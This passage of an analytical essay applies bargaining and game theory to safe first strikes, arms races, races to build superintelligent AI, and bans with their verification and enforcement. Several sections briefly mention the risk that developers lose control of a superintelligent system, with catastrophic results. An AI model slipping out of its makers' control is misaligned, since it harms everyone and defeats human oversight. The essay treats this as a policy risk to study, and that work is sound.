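Governments may also fail to settle because each knows things the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan understood its own army and Russia's weaknesses far better than the Russians did. Fearon thinks Russia might have been more willing to compromise if Japan had shared this knowledge, but Russia would have had no reason to believe mere announcements, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

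A safe first strike could create the same difficulty in an extreme form. If a navy learned to track its rival's submarines, it could not use that ability as a bargaining threat without prompting the rival to change how it hid them. The discovery would be most useful if kept secret, and the navy might attack while the rival still believed it could retaliate.

In their survey *Causes of War*, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2024) explain that whether states can settle peacefully depends heavily on whether both sides know the balance of power. If they do, and there is no first-strike advantage, dividing the disputed resource in proportion to military strength gives each side more than it could expect from war, so they don't need a binding treaty. If each side has private information about its strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Strong states need a larger share to be satisfied,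 but weak states would pretend to be strong to get that share too, unless doing so carried some risk of war.

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager (2010) finds that diplomatic statements alone can change what states believe about each other if a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, rather than only stand firm or back down. This is probably because a government won't lightly make a threat that might provoke such a response. When a first strike is safe, though, an honest warning could lead the threatened state to strike first and destroy the state that gave it.

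### The option of backing down

A frightened government can also give in. Suppose that, in the earlier secure-retaliation game, the government can end the crisis with a humiliating concession worth −20. Striking is worth −90 at best, so it never strikes. It waits if the chance of attack is below about 27 per cent and concedes if it is higher. Its rival can work this out too, so the rival has less reason to fear a desperate attack.

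This helps explain how a crisis could stay peaceful even though striking first is better than being struck. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) identifies four general conditions that ensure a game is completely stable despite first-strike advantages. It argues that the usual reasoning about crises focuses too narrowly on the advantage of going first. Fearon cites the paper as a reply to Schelling because it argues that rational adversaries do not develop a reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

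Powell reconsidered reasoning about states that face devastating retaliation even after a successful first strike. Bostrom's scenario removes that retaliation. With the payoffs of the earlier assurance game, the same concession helps much less. The government does best to wait if the chance of attack is below about 4 per cent, to strike if it is between about 4 and 48 per cent, and to concede if it is higher. Even this probably overstates the value of conceding, because a rival that could still disarm the government safely might demand more a month later, or attack anyway.

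Fear could also keep states out of crises. In the model from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. This would offer some protection if nuclear attacks came only out of smaller conflicts, but a government that can win safely at any time doesn't need to wait for a smaller conflict before attacking.

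### When talk can calm fear

Two governments that are only afraid of each other cannot easily settle the matter by saying so. Every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so a peaceful message proves little. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, nevertheless found a way for such messages to work.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. Almost all would prefer that neither built, but a few have such low costs that they will build whatever their rival does. Suppose every cost from 0 to 10 is equally likely, falling behind an armed rival costs 12, and getting ahead is worth 0.5. Five per cent of possible governments will build in any case. Fear of these governments leads others with fairly low costs to build for safety, bringing the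 total to 11 per cent. The higher share frightens more governments into building, so it rises to 17 per cent, then 25, until all of them build.

In general, an arms race is certain if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost of arming c, where F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is no higher than c, and d is the loss from falling behind. If governments with low costs are rare enough, arming can stop spreading before it reaches those with higher costs.

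Baliga and Sjöström then let each government call itself a hawk or a dove before it decides. If all the tougher governments say "hawk" and all the milder ones say "dove", an arms race still follows with certainty. A stranger arrangement works:

- Most governments have fairly high costs. They say "dove", and build only if the rival says "hawk".
- Fairly tough governments say "hawk". Two hawks both hold back, but a hawk and a dove both build.
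- Very tough governments say "dove" and build anyway.

The fairly tough governments mostly want to match their rival, and saying "hawk" lets them learn for certain what the rival will do. They would also otherwise have been the next to arm out of fear, so once they identify themselves, the remaining doves have less to worry about. If governments that build whatever their rival does are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

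Governments may not settle on this arrangement. They might ignore each other's messages, or adopt another version in which peace lasts only about half the time. Doves will also sometimes be deceived, as Britain was when Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he didn't intend to respect. A dovish message doesn't rule out a very tough rival, so in the assurance game, with its 4 per cent threshold, talk would fail if even 5 per cent of governments in the rival's position would strike regardless.

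Baliga and Sjöström call their results on communication "irrelevant" to decisions to start a war if the perceived first-mover advantage is large, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. Talk also can't resolve fear that comes from unreliable warning systems. In their later survey, they conclude that states generally can't escape this kind of mutual fear without a binding peace treaty, and that even a treaty may come too late if one side can launch a surprise attack before signing it.

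## Race models: when going first endangers everyone

A government launches a safe first strike to destroy its rival, but it can endanger everyone without wanting to destroy anyone if it rushes to be first with a technology that might go disastrously wrong. Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### Castle Bravissimo

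In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might conceivably set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Further calculations indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But bomb designers could make large errors. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The actual yield was 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the yield.

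In one version of Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, careful calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and scientists would need ten more years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. They might have decided to test the bomb to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

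No one in this scenario wants a catastrophe, but Bostrom still counts it as a Type-2a vulnerability because the rivalry gives powerful actors a reason to risk one. If the leaders would have gone ahead even without a rival, a catastrophe would simply be bad luck.

Physics determines whether a nuclear test can ignite the atmosphere, so a German test would have carried the same danger as an American one. If Germany was certain to test, an American test added no risk. If Germany had a 90 per cent chance of testing, an American test added only 0.1 percentage points, which is the 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere multiplied by the 10 per cent chance that Germany would not test. Each side can tell itself that it is adding very little danger, as long as it expects the other to go ahead.

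### The race to build superintelligence

Researchers who model this problem usually study a race to build superintelligent AI, a system that greatly exceeds human abilities at almost every intellectual task. Its makers might lose control of it, with terrible results for everyone. Unlike the danger of a burning atmosphere, this danger depends on how careful the winner is, and being careful takes time.

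Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues credit them with the first formal model of how competitors for superintelligence skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, probably because a competitor that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution it must give up to catch up.

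### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that states might not slow down even if the possible catastrophe were severe.

In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. Tan lets the loser have a share of the prize, but he expects that share to be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the average payoffs are:

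- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80 per cent, I is 8, V is 20 and D is 100. Deploying first is worth −12 and coming second −20, so each state wants to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −192 and −200, and going first is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range because the prize must be larger before a state can expect to gain from deploying.

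Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike between states that can retaliate. In that case, π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that waits gets 0, because deterrence keeps the peace. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

A higher D now deters a state, because it can avoid the damage by waiting. Waiting doesn't protect the racer in Tan's model, because it expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system. With a safe first strike, D hardly matters because the strike is almost sure to work (π is close to 1). Waiting may not bring peace in that case anyway.

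Everything therefore depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival instead has a chance g of deploying, the condition for going first becomes

V > (I + (1 − g)(1 − π)D)/π.

The table shows how large the prize must be before going first pays, with the same π and I.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
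| AI race, rival certain to deploy | 10 | 10 |
| AI race, rival 90 per cent likely to deploy | 12.5 | 35 |
| Nuclear first strike against a rival that can retaliate | 35 | 260 |
| AI race, counting both states' losses | 60 | 510 |

If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, a bad enough catastrophe will deter a state again. Tan's result is correct for a state that is certain its rival will not hold back, but few governments could be that certain. He notes that three RAND researchers, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to their modelling the choice before the race begins.

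Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. It thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 60 per cent. With D at 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worthless, because deploying is worth −28 and coming second −40. A higher D makes it more eager to deploy. Both governments could believe that their own system is the safer one. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up.

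He proposes either making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, or sharing the prize. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, the cost of global ruin, and concedes that nobody could post that much. For sharing to work with the numbers above, the loser would need about 42 per cent of the prize if D is 100 and 49 per cent if D is 1,000. But a state that had won complete dominance could refuse to share, which is the problem Fearon identified in bargaining over future power.

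### Whether states would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating if the assumptions behind calls for an American crash programme were true. They accept those assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

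To give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, the system would have to neutralize that power's ability to retaliate. This would make a safe first strike possible, and rivals might go to war to prevent the system's completion. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden leap in capability that produced the advantage would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

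Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. In the earlier assurance game, the threshold was 4 per cent. Far less trust is enough here because, if the rival races, holding back is only slightly worse than racing too.

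Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples leaves much less room for imperfect verification. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement could persuade it to hold back only by reducing the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Including the risks of war and tyranny from building would make restraint more attractive, as they intend, but nobody knows by how much. Their claim that verification could be far from perfect seems right with the payoffs in their illustration but doubtful with the numbers here.

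### When a pause serves each state

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favours a pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state wins after racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes enough care to remove the danger, but is less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures how much winning matters. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

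Take two equally capable states and let W be 1, so that the loser gets nothing. With one of the paper's settings, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The paper's formulas then give these payoffs:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.38 |
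| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.29 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when C is 4, it is an assurance game. When C is 12, pausing is always better, because racing adds too much danger even if the rival is already racing. The game changes from one type to the next when C is about 1.6 and about 8.9.

Between those values, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. When C is 4, it should pause if it puts that chance below about 69 per cent. This threshold passes the test that Chassang and Padró i Miquel derived for slightly uncertain rivals, which requires it to be above 50 per cent, but it would fail if C were below about 2.9.

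The result changes when one state has a clear lead, for example if it would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. In that case, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause even without trust, because the leader would pause whatever the other state did, and the other state has too little to gain by racing alone. A pause is also easier to reach if winning matters less or luck matters more. When the states are equal, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

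When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins safely in the end, which is why pausing is worth 0.5 on average. Under a permanent ban, neither would get the prize, so the model doesn't show that such a ban would serve their interests.

### Numbers that nobody knows

In these models, self-interest doesn't always require a state to race, and even a terrible risk doesn't always make it stop. We can't use them to tell which situation the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured C, and Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

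Roussel and co-authors argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is weak evidence about C, because a government can found a safety institute quite cheaply and still race. The model depends on how its leaders weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Two of the co-authors are from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a moratorium.

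It is also uncertain whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues credit Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum with important challenges to the assumption that it would. If the loser could catch up within a year, W would be smaller and every state would have less reason to race. The models also treat each country as a single player making one choice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people shape real policy, including politicians who must win the next election, and that a state that loses the race might still build its own dangerous system.

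### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race can also launch a preventive strike on its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. A government would have less reason to try to build superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck any attempt.

Katzke and Futerman had already described such attacks, but as a likely cause of war. A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the conflict limited. In a war game they cite, states that had fallen behind in the race regularly turned to military force.

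A rough calculation supports both sides of this dispute. Suppose a state thinks its rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and considers subordination as bad as nuclear war. If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, the state would prefer attacking to waiting as long as the chance of the attack causing nuclear war is below about 38 per cent. The threat to attack is therefore believable, but a state might carry it out despite a horrifying risk of nuclear war.

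A state carries out nuclear retaliation after it has been hit, when there is little doubt about what happened, but it must sabotage a superintelligence project before completion, when the work may still look like ordinary AI research. Gradual progress gives rivals time to recognize the danger and respond, while a sudden leap forces them to attack early on poor evidence or risk being too late. The threat of sabotage is therefore least reliable when progress is sudden, which is also when superintelligence is most likely to give a decisive advantage.

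Secrecy makes this harder. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project that needs enormous data centres, though they concede that this might change if developers could spread the work over many sites. They also point out that security good enough to stop spies makes an attack more tempting, because a rival that could steal the research would be able to keep pace and have less need to attack. Concentrating the project in a few secure places also makes it an easier target.

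Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a war over superintelligence may be enough to enforce a treaty against building it, without a standing plan to bomb violators. Like the other camp, they are relying on the threat of an attack. The two camps mainly disagree about whether that threat could keep the peace for long, which seems hard to settle in advance.

### Calls for a ban, and the two governments

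In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By September 2026, bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

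Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent American ban. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, companies would also have to suspend advanced AI work until regulators set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Unless other countries followed, the United States would pause while its rivals remained free to race, its worst outcome in most of the cases above.

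Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants laws that slow AI development but rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it can be built safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence" while Beijing called it a dialogue on AI, and explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China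 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The agreement he described covers military uses of AI and sets no limit on how powerful a system either country may build.

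## Theories of prohibition: why a ban is simple with an enforcer and hard without one

If the United States and China agreed to limit the power of their AI systems, no higher authority could make either one comply. A ban on first-strike weapons would have the same weakness. Bostrom argues that effective global governance, by which he means any reliable way of making every state comply on matters of vital security, would remove it. The solution to the safe first strike then "becomes trivial", he writes. The governing body would forbid all states to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it would order states to dismantle their weapons and would send inspectors wherever necessary to check that nobody rebuilt them. It might also keep its own arsenal to guard against breakout, which means rebuilding or revealing a banned capability faster than others can respond.

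The payoffs from the earlier games show why this would work. Suppose an authority reliably imposes a penalty of 60 on any state that strikes. Striking a waiting rival then yields −48 in the prisoner's dilemma and −52 in the assurance game, while waiting still yields 10. If the rival strikes, striking too yields −110 and waiting −100. Waiting is better in both games, whatever the rival does. Each state can therefore wait without trusting its rival, as long as it trusts the authority to impose the penalty.

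### Does Bostrom assume away the difficulty?

One could easily object that Bostrom solves the problem by assuming a solution. If "effective" governance means governance that can make states obey even when their survival seems to be at stake, then by definition it can make them obey a ban.

The best reply is that he is identifying the capacity the world would need, not explaining how to get it. He admits he says little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible downsides. This is still useful because identifying the capacity rules out some less demanding remedies. For example, one state's decision to be more cautious would do little to restrain the others.

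This reply seems right, but "trivial" is still too strong. Penalties change states' incentives, but the authority must also detect violations. Its own arsenal might not protect it either. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, one warhead can destroy ten others. A state that secretly built 20 warheads and knew where the authority kept its 100 could use ten to destroy them and threaten the world with the other ten. The authority would have to hide its weapons very well or rely on some other kind of force.

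A ban might also work without an authority to impose it, if sovereign states agreed to one and enforced it themselves. They would have to settle the terms, check that everyone was complying, and punish anyone who wasn't, all before somebody attacked.

### Agreeing on terms

States that all want a ban may still disagree about its terms, such as who dismantles first or which laboratories must close. Bostrom notes that total nuclear disarmament might also have to cover conventional forces, since a country that relies on nuclear weapons to make up for a small army would otherwise lose more than its rival.

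Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states trying to cooperate usually face two problems in turn. They first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they must enforce it. Researchers had often asked whether states fail to cooperate because they can't agree on terms or because they expect each other to cheat.

In his model, two states each have a preferred treaty. Both would rather have either treaty than none, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Let the benefits of cooperation be worth 1 a year. State 1 gets a share x under its own proposal and y under its rival's. Going without a treaty costs the two states c1 and c2 a year, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

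(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

Suppose each state proposes a treaty that gives it 70 per cent of the benefits, and each loses 1 a year without a treaty. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay is about a year and a half, and at 2 per cent it is nearly eight years. States that care more about the future have more to gain from winning the better deal and lose less by conceding next year instead of today.

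A government that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose by cheating, which makes a treaty enforceable, but it also has more reason to hold out for good terms before signing.

The danger of a first strike should shorten the delay. If each state lost 10 a year without a treaty instead of 1, the average delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from a year and a half to about ten weeks. But leaders must believe they face that loss. A government that thinks it would win a war, or that war is unlikely, may still hold out for years.

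The model allows only two possible treaties. If states can offer any compromise and know exactly what the others would accept, bargaining theory usually predicts immediate agreement. If they aren't sure what the others would accept, long standoffs are still possible, because a state may hold out to show that it doesn't need a deal.

Fearon argues that governments rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to enforce. Talks that collapse over terms are therefore mostly talks in which enforcement already looked possible. For this reason, he warns against concluding that enforcement is the smaller problem, even though he cites many studies of trade, finance and arms talks in which governments quarrelled over terms more than they worried about cheating. A ban on first-strike weapons might never reach serious bargaining.

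A government might also not want a deal at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be open to an agreement before asking how to enforce one is useful, and finds that today's nuclear rivals don't seem to be. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order while China and Russia want to overturn it.

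That claim is probably too strong for the safe first strike. Governments that want very different worlds can still agree that they don't want to be annihilated. His argument is stronger if one of them would rather destroy its rival than live with it, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, a state that wanted to cheat might comply if it expected the others to catch it.

### Verifying compliance

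Whether a state complies with a ban depends partly on how likely it is to be caught cheating. Suppose a state gains 50 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. It does better by complying only if the chance of detection is above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. If the gain is only 5, the chance must be above 5/15, or about 33 per cent. In general, the chance of detection must exceed the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught.

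| Detection needed for compliance to pay | Caught cheater loses 10 | Caught cheater loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating gains 50 | 83% | 33% |
| Undetected cheating gains 5 | 33% | 5% |

The gain from cheating depends on how many weapons other states still have. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter to a rival with 1,000 well-protected ones, but they could make their owner the most powerful state in a world with no other nuclear weapons. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that limiting a country with advanced nuclear technology to a hundred weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none. As states get closer to abolition, they need to be more certain that nobody is cheating.

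Inspectors must also catch the cheater before the work is finished. Suppose they have a 15 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret programme. If the programme takes a year, they have about an 86 per cent chance of catching it, which is enough to deter a state that would gain 50 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. If it takes three months, the chance falls to about 39 per cent, which is too low. A faster manufacturing method could therefore ruin a treaty even if the weapons were no more destructive.

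More inspections would seem to be the answer. But Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can fail because they reveal too much. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. The first can open itself to inspection, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also show the inspecting state how to attack it. An agreement must therefore satisfy two requirements:

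- Transparency: the inspecting state must have a high enough chance of detecting a violation.
- Security: it must not learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

No agreement is possible if the inspections needed to meet the first requirement violate the second. The results are similar when both states can arm.

If inspections had no military side effects, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would know at once if its rival started arming and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. Both would save the cost of an arms race while the deal held. It also wouldn't matter whether the rival secretly wanted to change the world order, which partly answers Trachtenberg. The result is less reassuring for a state that has dismantled its own arsenal, because it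 would be unarmed when its rival began to rearm, whereas without a treaty it would have kept its weapons.

Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after suspending the programmes, and many American officials took this as a sign that he was still hiding weapons.

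Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is hard to know, since perhaps no inspection would have satisfied a government that wanted Saddam gone. But Saddam's fear of the inspectors was reasonable, and it helped create the suspicion that led to war.

The same conflict could be severe between nuclear powers. An arsenal may survive an attack only because the enemy doesn't know where all of it is, and inspectors who count the missiles also learn their locations. In the purest version of Bostrom's scenario, however, each side could already find and destroy the other's weapons, so there would be little left to hide. States might then accept inspections more readily than they did in the Cold War. They would be most reluctant if they still hoped that a few hidden weapons would survive.

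States can reduce the conflict by limiting things that others can count without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors can also use equipment that shows whether a missile is of a banned type without revealing how it works. Or a third party can inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. That would supply part of what Bostrom wants from a world authority, and would not need an army, but it would work only if both sides trusted the third party to keep their secrets.

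Civilian uses create another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. States may want to stop an arms race without giving up the civilian benefits. A ban that allows civilian work makes cheating easier to hide, but if the ban forbids that work too, every state has to give up more and has more reason to refuse.

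How hard a ban is to inspect depends on the technology. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning freely available material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first by monitoring a few large plants that work slowly. To check the second, they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that a government could disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

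Bostrom suggests that biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence might make a first strike safe in the future. Most of these seem harder to separate from civilian work than nuclear missiles are, so even a world authority would have to decide how much medicine or manufacturing to restrict to be sure that nobody was building a weapon.

### Enforcing without an enforcer

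Suppose inspectors do catch someone. Without an authority, the other parties must decide what to do about it. In Fearon's 1998 model, they simply stop cooperating for good. This threat is enough if

detection time ≤ (1/r) × ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

for every party. Here a is what a state gains per year by cheating until the others find out, c is what it loses each year after cooperation ends, z is its annual benefit from the treaty, and ln is the natural logarithm.

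Suppose a treaty gives each of two states 0.5 a year, c is 1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If a state could gain 2 a year by cheating, the treaty holds as long as the other state would detect the cheating within about seven years. If cheating gains 20 a year, the limit falls to about nine months. If the treaty also divides the benefits 80–20, the state with the smaller share will cheat unless the other would detect it within about seven months.

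In this model, the victim of cheating survives and can stop cooperating, but the victim of a safe first strike may not survive. The other states would therefore have to act while the cheater was still building its weapons, perhaps by bombing the factory, as states have sometimes done to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even perfect evidence of cheating may be useless if it arrives after the weapons are finished.

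Punishment can also create a collective action problem. Suppose ten states would each gain 2 if one of them stopped the cheater, but that state would have to spend 3 to do it. The group would gain 17 overall, but no state would act alone because it would lose 1. Economic sanctions can have the same problem, because a country that stops trading with the cheater also hurts its own companies. States might agree in advance to share the expense, but then they would have to enforce that agreement too.

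Rearmament is a more believable threat because a state would do it for its own protection. If two rivals have dismantled their weapons and each needs a year to rebuild, neither can attack within an hour of deciding to, which gives diplomats time to work. But if one side starts rebuilding secretly and the other finds out two months later, the cheater may have usable weapons two months before its rival does. When a first strike is safe, that is enough time to launch one. In a serious crisis, each side might race to rebuild out of fear that the other had already started.

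### Finishing in time

Bostrom doubts that governments could do all this after the danger became obvious. They would need time to explain why an agreement was necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up the institutions. Domestic opposition or a few reluctant countries could delay the agreement for decades, and by the time one holdout was ready to join, another country might have changed its mind.

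Countries might have very little time to put safeguards in place once the danger is clear. Bostrom writes that they could even need the safeguards before everyone can see the danger. This could happen if governments denied the evidence, or if those who understood the technology could not explain the danger without also explaining how to build the weapon.

He uses the Cold War as a warning. He estimates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. The superpowers knew that they could destroy each other, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He calls this a failure to solve a "most obvious collective action problem". That may be unfair, because a government with a secure ability to retaliate could reasonably have preferred deterrence to a world without nuclear weapons, in which a few hidden bombs would have given their owner great power. States without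 that security would have more reason to want a ban, but they would also have less time to arrange one.

States can also negotiate too early. Before a weapon exists, nobody knows exactly what to ban or how inspectors could find it. But states may find it easier to accept equal terms at that stage, because they don't yet know who will be ahead. Once one country has a clear lead, an equal ban requires it to give up much more than the others.

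### When every state must police its own people

A ban among a few great powers need not include every small country at first. But if an individual could cause the catastrophe, for example with a single release of a pathogen that could kill billions, every state would have to police its own population, and one weak police force could put the whole world in danger.

Suppose 190 states each have a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing any misuse in a given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^190, or about 17 per cent a year. Over ten years it is about 85 per cent. To keep the worldwide risk below 1 per cent a year, each state would need to be about 99.995 per cent reliable. If 189 states were perfect but the last was 90 per cent reliable, the annual risk would still be 10 per cent.

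Real failures wouldn't be independent. A terrorist might look for the country with the weakest controls, which would raise the risk, while shared intelligence would lower it. Bostrom points out that American laboratories vet staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but that someone who failed could go to a country with looser rules.

Each state has a weak incentive to police the technology within its borders, because it pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. A government might also refuse on principle, because its citizens have a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country, even if otherwise well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Effective global governance could compel the country to act.

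Bostrom imagines an extreme form of surveillance that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would step in if it found something suspicious. At 140 dollars per person a year, he calculates, monitoring everybody on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom's claim is conditional, that such surveillance would be needed if a sufficiently destructive and accessible technology appeared.

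There is little evidence that such a technology will appear. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by how many people they could kill. Weapons became enormously more powerful up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend towards greater damage by small actors. This is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which might not follow any trend.

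Bostrom also concedes that better policing could make war between states more likely. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. A country that watched everyone might stop a lone attacker from releasing a pathogen but also be more willing to launch a first strike. Restraining such states would then require a stronger authority above them.

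### The dangers of a world authority

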